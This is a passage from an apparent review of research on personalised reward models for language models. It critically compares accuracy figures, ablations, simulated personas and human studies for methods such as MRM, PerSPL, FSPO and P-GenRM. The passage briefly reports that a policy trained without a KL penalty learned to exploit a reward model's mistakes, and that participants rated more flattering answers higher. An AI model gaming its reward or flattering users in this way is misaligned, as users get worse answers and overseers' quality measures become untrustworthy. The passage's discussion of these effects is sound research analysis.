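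The choice of baseline matters even more. On HelpSteer2 at α = 0.01, MRM beat the pooled model by 11.6 points but the original Skywork model by only 2. Training on the benchmark had made the pooled model worse than the original, probably because it had to fit 4,096 features to about 2,500 comparisons from users who contradicted one another. A provider would keep the original model, so 2 points is the more realistic estimate of the gain. The comparison with VPL is even less fair. Xu and colleagues ran VPL on GPT-2, the much older language model that its released code uses, so VPL's 59.6% on HelpSteer2 at α = 0.1 is little evidence about whether a code for each user is a good idea.

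PersonalLLM results also differ greatly between studies. The pooled model scored 89.0% here and 48.8% in the P-TTT comparison, and MRM scored 92.0% and 58.2%. The larger reward model surely accounts for some of the gap, since its features already capture much of what determines the ten reward models' scores. But even a small model trained on choices that most users share should do better than chance, so Wang and colleagues probably tested on pairs that divide users more evenly. PersonalLLM scores are hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers drew the users and chose the pairs.

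In both studies, the inventors of a rival method produced the scores for MRM. Both teams used the original code, and Wang and colleagues tuned each method as its authors recommend. But people generally know their own method best and have the most reason to get it working well, so an advantage of a point or two for the new method deserves some suspicion. Both studies also found that MRM beats a pooled model, which is more persuasive because neither team stood to gain from that result.

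### More noise and more comparisons

Simulation also lets researchers change one feature of the data at a time. Xu and colleagues compared PerSPL with MRM on HelpSteer2 while reversing a growing share of users' choices at random. Both methods became less accurate, but PerSPL remained more accurate than MRM throughout. Its lead reached 5.1 points when 40% of choices were reversed and 6.7 points when half were.

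The last of these figures calls for caution, because when half of all choices are reversed at random, the recorded choices contain no information about anyone's taste. PerSPL can't have learned the users' preferences better than MRM from such data, so its biggest lead must have another cause. Random reversals are also a crude model of human error, because they are equally likely for easy and difficult choices.

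Varying the number of comparisons produced a more useful result. For seen users, PerSPL led MRM by 0.8 to 1.1 points whether each user supplied 50, 100 or 200 comparisons. Xu and colleagues then kept 50 comparisons per seen user and increased the number from each unseen user. Going from 10 to 50 comparisons per unseen user raised PerSPL's accuracy from 65.5% to 66.0% and its lead over MRM from 0.8 to 1.3 points, which implies that MRM scored 64.7% in both cases.

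Five times as much evidence about a new user made no visible difference to MRM. The figures appear to average seen and unseen users, so they could hide a small gain for unseen users, and PerSPL's gain for unseen users may be about one point. The lack of visible improvement fits the suspicion, raised by MRM's tiny inner steps, that its accuracy comes mostly from the shared basis functions. Ten comparisons may also be enough to reveal most of what can be learned about a user who weighs five qualities, many of which tend to occur together.

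In a further experiment, unjudged answers helped PerSPL less when they came from language models that had not written any of the labelled answers. On PersonalLLM with a fifth of the choices reversed, adding unjudged answers raised accuracy from 81.5% to 84.7% when the same models had written both sets, but only to 82.2% when two other models had written all the unjudged answers. The benefit could therefore shrink when a provider releases a new model.

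### When adaptation lowers accuracy

Methods that mix shared functions need functions that differ from each other. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, studied this in reward models with several scoring functions, called experts, and a router that weights each expert based on the prompt. They trained the models on pooled comparisons, without identifying users. To adapt a model, they froze its experts and fitted only the router to a few new comparisons.

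With ordinary training, the experts behaved much alike and the router weighted them almost equally. Wang, Mu and colleagues therefore added penalties that push the router to rely on only a few experts for each prompt but use all of them across prompts, and that discourage correlated judgments among the experts. They call the result a sparse mixture.

They first tested adaptation to one quality at a time, such as creativity or scientific rigour, using a dataset in which the preferred answer changes with the quality. With 50 comparisons, the sparse model's accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%, and the ordinary mixture's rose by 9.6 points to 53.5%. Both started below 50% because the pooled training data often favoured the opposite answer. Five comparisons were enough for a gain of about 14 points. When they trained the models on another dataset, the sparse model lost its lead. A simpler method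 that reweights 20 separate scoring functions scored slightly higher, at 80.0% against 79.2%.

On five PersonalLLM users, adaptation made two of the models worse. The ordinary mixture fell from 93.5% to 92.7% after 50 comparisons, and a mixture that encourages even use of the experts fell from 93.5% to 92.6%. The sparse mixture improved from 91.6% to 94.1%, which is only 0.6 points above the ordinary mixture before adaptation.

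This test left little room for improvement. Each pair set a user's highest-ranked answer against the lowest-ranked one, and a single reward model with no personalisation already predicted 92.4% of the choices. With so few users, losses of less than a point could be due to chance, but they still illustrate the risk that adaptation adds more error than it removes. A provider could guard against this by holding back some of the user's comparisons and using the adapted model only if it predicts them better than the unpersonalised model does.

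### Personas played by a language model

Simulated users defined by formulas have tidy preferences. To train FSPO, Singh and colleagues instead wrote descriptions of people and had a language model choose answers as each person would. Their largest task, Roleplay, has 1,500 of these personas, 30 for each combination of age, gender and region. Some questions are general, and others suit a particular group, such as a question about retirement for an older person.

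Training on simulated users borrows from robotics, where training in many varied simulations can prepare a robot for the real world. The data had to be diverse, but the users also needed enough in common for the model to learn how tastes vary.

Diverse answers were hard to get because a language model tends to give much the same answer each time. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical, ten answers to the same question from one model averaged 0.96. Making the model's choice of words more random reduced similarity only to 0.94. Singh and colleagues then asked the model to list different viewpoints on the question and write an answer from each. For a question about learning to cook, one answer might recommend online videos and another a cooking class. Similarity fell to 0.78, and to 0.71 when several language models wrote the answers.

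The personas also had to make consistent choices. If a short description omits food preferences, for example, the language model playing the persona has to guess them, and its guesses may vary. Singh and colleagues therefore refined the descriptions step by step. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read a persona and two answers and either chose one or reported that the description was insufficient. When the description was insufficient, GPT-4o picked an answer at random and added a detail to the persona that would justify the same choice in future.

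They measured the effect by repeatedly sampling the label for the same persona and pair. The labels' average entropy, a measure of unpredictability, fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. This is roughly the difference between a coin that lands on one side 66% of the time and one that does so 97% of the time.

This makes the data easier to learn from, but it may also remove inconsistencies that real people have. Singh and colleagues give the example of a persona who prefers vegan cake recipes in one comparison and a steakhouse for date night in another. They treat this as an error to fix, though many real people would make both choices. They also checked how often users disagreed and regenerated the data when disagreement was too frequent. The overlap between users that meta-learning needs therefore comes partly from how they built the data.

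In the main test, GPT-4o was given a persona that FSPO had not trained on and chose between FSPO's answer and one from the original language model, which had no information about the user. Given eight comparisons from the user, FSPO won 82.6% of the time. When it first used those comparisons to write a description of the user, its win rate rose to 90.3%, close to the 90.9% that the original model reached when given the true persona.

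Only part of the gain over 50% comes from personalisation. Ordinary preference training on the same kind of data, apparently without the user's comparisons in the input, reached 72.4%. Few-shot adaptation accounts for about 10 points beyond that, and the written description for nearly 8 more. The original model reached 63.2% when given the user's comparisons without further training, and VPL reached 67.3%.

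Here the win rate rose from 65.7% with one comparison to 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight, whereas additional comparisons hardly helped on HelpSteer2. There is more to learn about a persona with a dozen interests than about a set of five weights. More training data generally helped too, although the win rate was slightly lower with a quarter of the data (69.5%) than with a tenth (70.1%).

An inferred description can match the true persona only loosely. In one example, the true persona was a 53-year-old travel blogger who valued long-term financial security and dark humour. The model described someone who loved nature and put personal growth ahead of material wealth, and mentioned neither the blog nor the humour. It did identify her interest in well-being and responsible choices, which led to its suggestions for volunteering. Many answers may need only a rough impression of the user, or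 GPT-4o may be a lenient judge.

GPT-4o's role makes it hard to tell which. It helped to write the personas, and the judge that produced the win rates read the same descriptions that had determined the training labels. Singh and colleagues also discarded verdicts that changed when they swapped the order of the two answers. This removes a known bias but probably also many close calls, which would push the win rate further from 50%. The results show that FSPO can infer from a few choices what a language model predicts a described person would like. They don't show whether an actual person who fits the description would like it too, which Singh and colleagues tested with human participants.

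## Tests on the recorded choices of real people

Researchers can test a personalised reward model on real people's past choices, without recruiting anyone, if the dataset records who made each comparison. In most such tests, the gain over a pooled model is two percentage points or less, far below the largest gains on simulated users.

### Three datasets

PRISM contains people's conversations with language models, many about values and controversial topics. Participants rated several answers at each turn on a scale from 1 to 100, and researchers convert the ratings into comparisons. Cai and colleagues kept 1,287 participants with about six dialogues each. They used half of each person's data for training or adaptation and half for testing, which leaves only about three dialogues for adapting to an unseen user. Singh and colleagues doubt that PRISM resembles ordinary use, because some prompts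 repeat conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the moon landing was faked, and others ask the model to take sides in a war.

Reddit TLDR has far fewer people and far more data about each. After Cai and colleagues removed annotators with fewer than 50 judgments, 40 remained, with about 3,750 comparisons each. To imitate scarce feedback, they trained on 100 or 150 comparisons from each of 20 annotators, then adapted the model to each of the 20 unseen annotators using 50 comparisons. Each person had nearly 1,900 test comparisons, enough to measure the model's accuracy for that person to within a percentage point or two. But 20 training users are a small sample of how tastes vary, and people who judge summaries as a task may all apply much the same standard.

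Chatbot Arena is a website where people put their own questions to two anonymous language models and pick the better answer. It comes closest to everyday chatbot use. After removing ties, Xu and colleagues found 38 users with enough comparisons for their test. They used 25 comparisons from each of 19 seen users and 12 from each of 19 unseen users. The test set has 571 comparisons, about 15 per person. At an accuracy of 79%, the standard error is about 1.7 points, which is larger than many of the differences between methods.

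### MRM on equal terms

Cai and colleagues tested MRM with features from an older and a newer version of the Skywork reward model. No other trained method used the newer features, and the only other entry that did was the newer Skywork model itself, without further training. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over seen and unseen users, with 100 comparisons per seen user on Reddit TLDR.

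| Method | Skywork features | PRISM | Reddit TLDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, no further training | Older | 59.5 | 62.6 |
| Pooled model | Older | 64.4 | 67.8 |
| LoRe | Older | 63.0 | 68.3 |
| MRM | Older | 64.9 | 68.8 |
| Skywork, no further training | Newer | 60.3 | 64.4 |
| MRM | Newer | 65.3 | 69.6 |

On the older features, MRM beats its best rival by half a percentage point on both PRISM, where that rival is the pooled model, and Reddit TLDR, where it is LoRe. The published improvements of 1.4% and 1.9% are larger because they compare MRM on the newer features with rivals on the older ones, and because they are relative. On PRISM, 65.3 is 1.4% more than 64.4, but the difference is 0.9 percentage points. The newer features account for 0.4 of those 0.9 points, and for 0.8 of the 1.3 points on Reddit TLDR.

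When both models use the same features, MRM leads the pooled model by 0.5 points on PRISM and 1.0 on Reddit TLDR. Cai and colleagues repeated each test with 20 random divisions of the users, and MRM's average accuracy with the older features typically varied by 0.2 to 0.4 points from one division to another. A half-point lead is therefore probably not due to how the users were divided, although every division draws on the same people.

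Most of the improvement came from learning what these people like as a group. Training the pooled model on the population's comparisons raised accuracy by 4.9 points on PRISM and 5.2 on Reddit TLDR, and adapting to individuals added a tenth to a fifth as much. Other personalised methods gained less on PRISM, where VPL and Group Preference Optimization finished within 0.2 points of the pooled model and LoRe finished 1.4 points below it.

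### The worst-served users

Cai and colleagues also report the average accuracy for the tenth of users whom MRM served worst. In what appears to be the PRISM test, it is 37.9% for both seen and unseen users, which is worse than guessing.

The figure is misleading because Cai and colleagues used the same test results to identify the worst-served users and to measure how badly the model served them. A user can land in the bottom tenth because the model misjudges their taste or because of bad luck on a small number of test comparisons.

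Cai and colleagues report average accuracy of 38% for the worst tenth of users, 43 to 44% for the worst fifth and 53% for the worst half. Chance could produce this whole pattern even if the model were equally accurate for everyone. If it had a 65% chance of predicting each choice, and each user had ten independent test comparisons, it would still predict only three or four choices correctly for some users. The worst tenth would average 37%, the worst fifth 44% and the worst half 53%.

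This conclusion depends on assuming ten comparisons per user. With 40 per user, the worst tenth of users would average about 52%, and a result of 38% would be a sign of a real problem. But comparisons from one PRISM dialogue can share answers, so 40 of them may carry less information than 40 independent comparisons. A fairer method would identify the worst-served users on half of the test data and measure their accuracy on the other half.

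For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether MRM's extra weight on hard users helps them. The Robust Personalization Objective, which adds this weight, raised accuracy for the worst tenth of users by 0.4 points among seen users and 0.7 among unseen ones, but those accuracies varied by about a point between divisions. It also raised average accuracy by 0.3 to 0.4 points, and a general improvement tends to raise accuracy for the worst tenth too.

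### A re-test by a rival team

Xu and colleagues tested MRM again when they introduced PerSPL, this time giving the pooled model and LoRe the same newer Skywork features as MRM. The plain shared basis in the table is PerSPL without its two additions, the centring penalty and the unjudged answers. The Reddit TLDR results use 100 comparisons per seen user.

| Method | Reddit TLDR, seen | Reddit TLDR, unseen | Chatbot Arena, seen | Chatbot Arena, unseen |
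|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, no further training | 64.5 | 64.6 | 80.3 | 76.9 |
| Pooled model | 63.2 | 64.3 | 80.3 | 78.1 |
| LoRe | 65.3 | 68.4 | 81.3 | 78.4 |
| Plain shared basis | 69.5 | 69.7 | Not tested | Not tested |
| MRM | 70.0 | 69.8 | 80.7 | 77.2 |
| PerSPL | 70.7 | 70.1 | 83.0 | 81.0 |

MRM's accuracy on Reddit TLDR is close to the 69.6% that Cai and colleagues found with the same features, so a competing team has now reproduced that result. Its lead of 5.5 points over the pooled model for unseen users is less trustworthy. The pooled model scored 3.5 points lower here than in Cai and colleagues' test, despite the better features, and its accuracy varied by about four points between runs. It also did slightly worse than Skywork with no further training. If the pooled model had matched its score from the earlier test, MRM's lead would be about two points.

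For unseen users on Chatbot Arena, MRM scored lower than both LoRe and the pooled model. Over all users, LoRe led MRM by 0.9 points, or about five of the 571 test comparisons, and MRM led the untrained Skywork model by 0.3 points, or about two comparisons. This test can't establish which of the three is best.

PerSPL's lead over LoRe is larger, at 2.2 points over all users, or about a dozen comparisons. Xu and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.8 to 3.2 points, but they calculated it from five runs that only reassigned the same 38 people to the seen and unseen groups. The interval doesn't account for how the result might change with another 38 people, or with other conversations from the same ones.

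Xu and colleagues tested PerSPL with and without its unjudged answers on Reddit TLDR, which gives a clearer measure of what those answers contribute. With the centring penalty, the unjudged answers raised accuracy for seen users by 1.3 points with 100 comparisons each and by 1.8 with 150. For unseen users, the gains were 0.6 and 0.0. Without the penalty, the same answers lowered accuracy for seen users by about six points. The method seems to help mainly with people whose comparisons were used in the original training.

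### Learned start or shared basis

Cai and colleagues credit much of MRM's success to its learned starting weights. When they removed the meta-learning and trained each user's weights independently, accuracy for unseen users fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, equal to LoRe's score on PRISM. The pooled model scored 64.2%, so with very little data per person, fitting individual weights improved accuracy slightly with meta-learning but reduced it without.

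Removing meta-learning in the ablation also removes the query set and the restriction to very few steps, both of which guard against overfitting, so the ablation doesn't isolate the effect of the starting weights. A model could avoid most of the loss by staying close to a sensible average across users, without learning much about any one of them.

Cai and colleagues also varied the number of basis functions, starting from one, which gives a clearer idea of how much the user weights contribute. With a single function and positive weights, every user gets the same rankings, so the model isn't personalised even if it goes through the whole meta-learning procedure. Adding a second function improved results only slightly, and adding more made no noticeable difference. Personal weights may account for only part of that slight improvement, since a second function also makes the shared model more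 flexible.

The same doubt applies to MRM because its inner steps are tiny. It takes "one or a few" of them to adapt to a new user. If both weights start at 0.5, even five steps that move them in opposite directions at the PRISM learning rate change their ratio only from 1 to about 1.02. A change that small alters the ranking of two responses only when the two basis functions prefer different responses by almost equal margins.

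However, when Cai and colleagues used more comparisons from unseen users, accuracy rose steadily for MRM and the other methods they included. The user's own choices must therefore matter to some extent, even if the weights move very little.

Xu and colleagues' plain shared basis has no learned start and fits user weights as LoRe does. For unseen users on Reddit TLDR, it scored 69.7% and MRM scored 69.8%; with 150 comparisons per seen user, both scored 69.6%. MRM led by 0.5 to 1.0 points for seen users. The plain basis also beat LoRe by 1.3 points for unseen users, another sign that details of training can matter more than the learned start.

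But each unseen user on Reddit TLDR supplied 50 comparisons, and in theory a learned starting point helps most when there are only a few. PRISM would be a better test of its benefit, but Xu and colleagues did not test PerSPL there. A well-trained shared basis seems to be enough for users with dozens of comparisons. The ablation favours meta-learning for users with three or four, though meta-learning may help mainly by preventing overfitting.

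### A reward model that writes out its criteria

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, February 2026) replaced the user weights with written reasoning. Its reward model takes three of the user's past choices and generates a description of what this person probably wants from an answer to the current question. It then lists weighted criteria and scores each candidate answer against them. The criteria can change with the question, so for the same user the model might reward brevity in one setting and expressiveness in another.

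The model learns in three stages. It first imitates a filtered set of worked examples written by OpenAI's o3 model. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for scoring the user's chosen answer higher and, with half as much weight, for reasoning that covers the user's stated or inferred wishes. The last stage gradually adds more difficult pairs and rewards only the correct choice.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on a benchmark with data from 131 Chatbot Arena users and 720 PRISM users. Both datasets had already been filtered for cases that are difficult and likely to depend on the user, so the scores aren't comparable with those above. The results below, in per cent, are for language models with eight billion parameters.

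| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| VPL | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| Pooled model | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 69.8 | 62.8 |
| P-GenRM | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| P-GenRM, averaged over 24 verdicts | 75.9 | 68.1 |

P-GenRM beat the pooled model by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena (standard error about two points) and by 2.0 points on PRISM (about 0.6). These gains are larger than MRM's, but they also include any effect of using a model that reasons instead of one that outputs a single number. A pooled model with 70 billion parameters reached 71.1% on Chatbot Arena without personal information, closing most of the gap to P-GenRM.

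The method in the last row averages 16 sets of scores based on the user's own choices and eight based on the choices of similar users. Averaging makes almost any inconsistent judge more accurate, even one with no information about the user. Averaging 32 sets based on the user's own choices gave nearly the same result, 75.6% and 67.7%, so similar users contributed little beyond more scores to average.

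When Zhang and colleagues gave P-GenRM only the choices of eight similar users, accuracy fell to 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM. This is good evidence that the user's own history affects the model's scores, but it doesn't show how much that history helps, because the wrong history may be worse than none. A comparison with the same model trained to reason without any history would be more useful.

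On Chatbot Arena, P-GenRM's accuracy was 59.8% with one past choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. Zhang and colleagues suggest that three is the minimum needed to see a consistent pattern, but it is hard to see why a third choice would add eight points and a fourth nothing. With one or two choices, P-GenRM did worse than the pooled model, so a service that relied on it would need another model for its newest users.

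PRISM also gives P-GenRM's approach an advantage that other datasets may not. Participants described the style they wanted and rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity, and Zhang and colleagues' prompt can include both. They tested the prompt on o3, without further training, against SynthesizeMe, which infers one fixed persona from past choices. Their prompt scored 5.4 points higher on PRISM but only 1.4 points higher on Chatbot Arena. Letting the criteria vary with the question may help, but the extra information could explain much of the larger gain on PRISM.

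Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the model favours common tastes. They sorted the PRISM test comparisons into 50 groups by the preferences the model had inferred. The groups contained between 18 and 930 comparisons. The model's accuracy ranged from 58% to 75% across groups, with a standard deviation of four points. Chance alone would give a standard deviation of nearly five points for groups of the median size, 105 comparisons. The results therefore show no sign that the model is much less accurate for some groups than others, though group averages could hide low accuracy for people with unusual tastes if they are scattered across the groups.

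### A much larger gain on PRISM

Singh and colleagues report a much larger gain than any of these. FSPO, which takes the user's comparisons as input, predicted 82.8% of held-out choices on PRISM, compared with 61.7% for ordinary preference training on the pooled data. This gain of 21 points is about forty times MRM's gain on equal features.

The paper describes this test in a single paragraph, with no error bars, no number of comparisons per user and no account of how each user's data was divided. The division could greatly affect the result. Suppose a participant rates three answers to the same prompt at 90, 60 and 30, which yields three comparisons. If the model's input shows the first answer beating the second and the second beating the third, the model can infer that the first beats the third without learning anything about the person's taste in other conversations.

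Reserving some users for testing doesn't prevent this, because the overlap is between one person's comparisons. Researchers have to keep whole dialogues apart instead. Nothing in the paragraph indicates that Singh and colleagues made this mistake, and FSPO may have some real advantage from fine-tuning a whole language model. But until someone repeats the result with separate dialogues and a clear account of the data, the result is weak evidence that few-shot adaptation can predict four out of five choices on PRISM.

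### Why the gains are small

Errors in the recorded choices are an obvious suspect. If a share ε of the test choices are random reversals of what people really prefer, a model with true accuracy a will have a measured accuracy of

ε + (1 − 2ε)a.

If a fraction ε of the recorded choices is reversed, the measured gain is the true gain multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With a fifth of choices reversed, a true gain of five points would be measured as three.

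However, this kind of noise can't be masking a large gain for MRM on PRISM. Even a perfect model would have a measured accuracy of only 1 − ε, and MRM reached 64.9%, so ε can be at most about 35%. At that limit, the measured gain of 0.5 points would correspond to a true gain of 1.7 points. Errors in the comparisons used for adaptation are a separate problem, because they can prevent the model from learning a person's taste.

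Broad agreement among users also limits what personalisation can add. When two answers differ clearly in quality, most people will prefer the same one. On Chatbot Arena, the Skywork model predicted 78.6% of choices without any training on these users. The 21.4% it got wrong must include careless choices and cases where the model misjudged quality, as well as differences in individual taste.

Even direct information about what people want helps only modestly. On a sample of PRISM, Zhang and colleagues asked o3 to predict choices with different facts about the user:

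| Information about the user | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 62.4 |
| Self-description | 63.2 |
| Demographic details | 63.3 |
| Ratings of how much each quality matters | 63.6 |
| Persona inferred from past choices | 64.0 |
| Stated wishes about style | 64.2 |
| Persona, stated wishes and quality ratings | 66.2 |

Together, the last three kinds of information added 3.8 points. A method that has to infer this information from a few choices might gain less, unless the choices reveal something that people leave out when they describe themselves.

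Too few comparisons could plausibly explain the results on PRISM, where an unseen user supplies about three dialogues. This explanation is less convincing on Reddit TLDR, where MRM led by only about one point when the models used the same features, even with 50 comparisons per unseen user. In Cai and colleagues' tests, MRM was also no more accurate for seen users than for unseen users, although seen users supplied at least twice as many comparisons. Agreement among annotators, or features that fail to capture their differences, seems a more likely cause on Reddit TLDR.

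A person's tastes may also vary with the situation. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that MRM assumes fixed preferences. If someone wants short answers while driving and long ones at home, a model with one set of weights for that person will treat their choices as inconsistent, and more comparisons would only move its estimate closer to the average of the two.

To separate these explanations, researchers need to know how often people repeat their own choices, which none of these four studies measured. If someone prefers one answer with probability p, the chance of making the same choice twice is p² + (1 − p)². If people repeated their choices 80% of the time, a perfect personalised model could predict at most about 89% of them. The same calculation applied to agreement between people gives a limit for pooled models. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the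 time, which gives a limit of about 84%. If both rates held for the same set of equally divisive pairs, perfect personalisation would add five percentage points. To measure the real gain, researchers would have to show some pairs to the same person twice and to several different people.

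## Studies of the answers that users receive

High pairwise accuracy shows that a reward model can predict choices between existing answers. Providers, however, use reward models for best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning. Both methods favour answers that the reward model overrates, and recorded comparisons may contain few of these. Cai and colleagues tested MRM only on recorded choices, so there is no direct evidence about the answers users would receive from a system that used it.

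### Accurate scores and better answers

*Personalized RewardBench*, released in April 2026, examines the link between accuracy and the quality of answers. It contains 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Each question has a rubric that lists about five things the user wanted from an answer. Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, wrote one answer that follows the rubric and one that deliberately avoids it. A reward model is correct if it scores the first answer higher.

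Human raters gave the first kind of answer at least 4.8 out of 5 for meeting the user's wishes, and the second kind less than 1.5. The two kinds were closer in general quality. On questions about society, for example, they averaged 4.97 and 4.30 for helpfulness.

Gemini-3-Flash had the highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas, 75.94% on lifestyle questions. The model had no information about the user, so this score does not measure personalisation. It could still beat chance because some rubrics include things that most people want and the rejected answers were slightly worse in general. With the rubric, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%.

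The benchmark also supplies a profile of each user, consisting of ten past questions. Adding the raw profile to the input made ordinary reward models less accurate. Their accuracy recovered, and often improved, when another model first turned the profile into a predicted rubric. But the profiles don't include which answers users preferred, and each user contributes only one test question, so the benchmark can't test adaptation from a few comparisons.

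The research team tested whether more accurate reward models lead to better answers. They used each of six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a small language model, and also as the reward for training that language model. A larger language model then scored the resulting answers against the users' rubrics. The table shows averages over the three subject areas, and the maximum rubric score is 1.

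| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Score, best of 16 | Score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| InternLM2, 7 billion parameters | 70.9 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 68.5 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Skywork, 1 billion | 66.9 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Skywork, 3 billion | 66.8 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 65.9 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| InternLM2, 1.8 billion | 54.4 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

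The reward model with the highest benchmark accuracy produced the best answers, but the one with the lowest was a close second. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and answer quality was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. The correlations for two older personalised benchmarks were lower, between 0.03 and 0.14. However, a random ordering of six models would give a correlation of at least 0.26 about a third of the time and at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time, so this is very weak evidence that the benchmark predicts answer quality.

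The same reward model can also improve answers when used to select them but make them worse when used for training. On questions about society, selecting answers with the largest InternLM2 model raised the rubric score from 0.14 to 0.19, but training on its scores lowered the rubric score to 0.01. The team had switched off the usual penalty that keeps a language model near its starting point. Without that penalty, the language model can keep learning to exploit the reward model's mistakes during training, whereas best-of-N can only choose from 16 existing answers.

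### Two studies with participants

Singh and colleagues tested FSPO on 50 people from Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants. The group was evenly split across genders and continents. In one session, each person read 20 questions with two answers each and picked the answer they preferred. FSPO's information about each person came from their first nine choices. In the remaining eleven questions, one answer came from FSPO and the other from a model without personalisation.

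FSPO won 68.2% of comparisons with its base model, a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, and 72.3% of comparisons with a version of that model fine-tuned on the varied answers in FSPO's training data. With simulated users, it had won 82.6% of comparisons with the base model.

Singh and colleagues kept the answers to about 250 words, removed formatting such as bullet points, and matched the number of viewpoints in each pair. This stopped FSPO from winning just by writing more, but it also prevented FSPO from giving shorter answers to users who prefer them, which is one of the simplest forms of personalisation.

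Singh and colleagues chose the questions themselves rather than having participants write them. They used harmless requests for recommendations, like asking for a good podcast, and avoided political and moral topics. Recommendations leave a lot of room for taste, so the gain might be smaller for a question about tax or a programming error. A single session also can't show whether people would still prefer the personalised answers after weeks of use. The effect of using a stronger base model is unclear too, because it might make better use of the comparisons but would be harder to beat.

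Shenfeld and colleagues ran a similar study of PReF with 28 volunteers, although their breakdown of the results covers 25. The volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. Each compared two answers to each of 30 prompts, without knowing that the task had two parts. PReF chose the first 15 pairs to learn the person's weights, and the other 15 tested the result.

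GPT-4o wrote the baseline answers, and Shenfeld and colleagues then had it revise each one many times with random pairs of traits, such as formal and humorous. PReF selected the revision with the highest reward for each user, so the study directly tested best-of-N sampling. The selected answers beat the baseline 67% of the time, with a 95% interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. Some volunteers almost always preferred the personalised answer, while others were close to indifferent. PReF had learned its basis functions from simulated users who varied in only seven qualities, and these may not have included anything the indifferent volunteers cared about.

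### How far the win rates can be trusted

Singh and colleagues report a p-value of 5.65 × 10⁻⁹ from a binomial test, which treats every judgment as independent. But someone who likes FSPO's style will tend to choose it repeatedly, so eleven judgments from one person carry less information than one judgment from each of eleven people. Even in the worst case, where each participant counts as a single observation, a 68% win rate among 50 people would give a p-value below 0.01, so repeated judgments cannot account for FSPO's advantage.

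Differences between participants make the size of the effect less certain. PReF's interval extends 9.6 points on either side of the average. It would extend about 4.5 points if the 420 judgments were independent, so Shenfeld and colleagues probably allowed for differences between people. If FSPO's participants differed to the same extent, the interval around 68.2% would run from roughly 61% to 75%.

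The published statistics for FSPO are also hard to reconcile. Fifty people and eleven questions give 550 judgments, but the p-value is consistent with a win rate of 68.2% from about 250 judgments. The win rate of 72.3% is reported with a margin of 1.34 points. If that margin is a standard error, it would require about 1,100 independent judgments.

A bigger problem is that neither study isolates the effect of personalisation. FSPO's training could have improved its answers for all users, whatever their preferences. In the simulated tests, ordinary preference training accounted for most of its lead over the base model. PReF's personalised answers had all gone through a revision that the baseline answers had not, and people may have liked the revised versions better for that reason alone. Both studies could have checked this by showing some participants answers based on another person's choices.

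### Personal against pooled training

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared personalised training with pooled training on the same data. In September 2025 they invited back people who had taken part in PRISM about two years earlier, and 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned. Each person talked to four language models without knowing which was which. The first was the base model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned the second on everyone's PRISM preferences, and the third on the same preferences plus information about who had expressed them. The fourth was a Llama model with a description of the user in its prompt.

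The personalised model has ten extra input vectors for each person. These are a weighted mix of shared components, much as LoRe mixes basis reward functions, but the method trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model. It is not a few-shot method, because it learned each participant's weights during training, from PRISM data, which contain about 46 ratings per person on average. An unseen user would get a generic set of vectors. The study therefore tests personalisation for users seen in training, with more feedback than a new user would normally give.

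Participants held four conversations with each model: one on any topic, one about their values, one about a controversial subject and one about their emotional wellbeing. They first chose between the four models' answers to the same opening message. After talking to all four models, they ranked and rated them, and said how much they would pay for each.

| Model | First answer chosen (%) | Rating compared with base (100-point scale) | Weekly payment compared with base |
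|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8 | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled training | 28.5 | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Base model | 22.0 | 0 | 0 |
| User description in the prompt | 17.7 | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

In trials where people chose one of the two models being compared, the personalised model beat the base model 59% of the time and the pooled model 53% of the time. Pooled training alone produced about three quarters of the improvement in ratings. The 1.5-point difference between personalised and pooled training was statistically significant, but the difference in final rankings was not. The difference in first choices narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests.

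Longer answers explain part of the fine-tuned models' advantage over the base model. Opening answers averaged about 355 characters for the two fine-tuned models and 306 for the base model. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen, so 49 characters would multiply the odds by about 1.25, which is most of the pooled model's advantage of 1.31. The personalised model kept a significant lead over the base model after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, which suggests that individual training did more than lengthen the answers. Participants also rated more flattering answers higher, so a high rating doesn't prove that an answer served them better.

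The small gain from individual training agrees with the results on recorded choices, where most of the improvement also came from learning what people like as a group. A change in the participants' tastes since PRISM is unlikely to explain the small gain, because 92% said that the description of their ideal AI system they had written in 2023 still fitted. A method that learns to adapt from a few comparisons might do better than this one, but no study here has compared such a method with pooled training on real users.

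Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's PRISM profile. Across all trials it ranked the four models much as people had, although it put the pooled model first when it judged the real conversations. It was much less reliable about individuals. It identified a person's favourite of the four conversations 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and only 32% of the time when it held the conversations itself. The participants themselves ranked their highest-rated conversation first only 69% of the time. A language model playing users may therefore be good enough to compare very different systems, but it is a poor judge of the small gains that individual training seems to offer.

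### Reward models in deployed products

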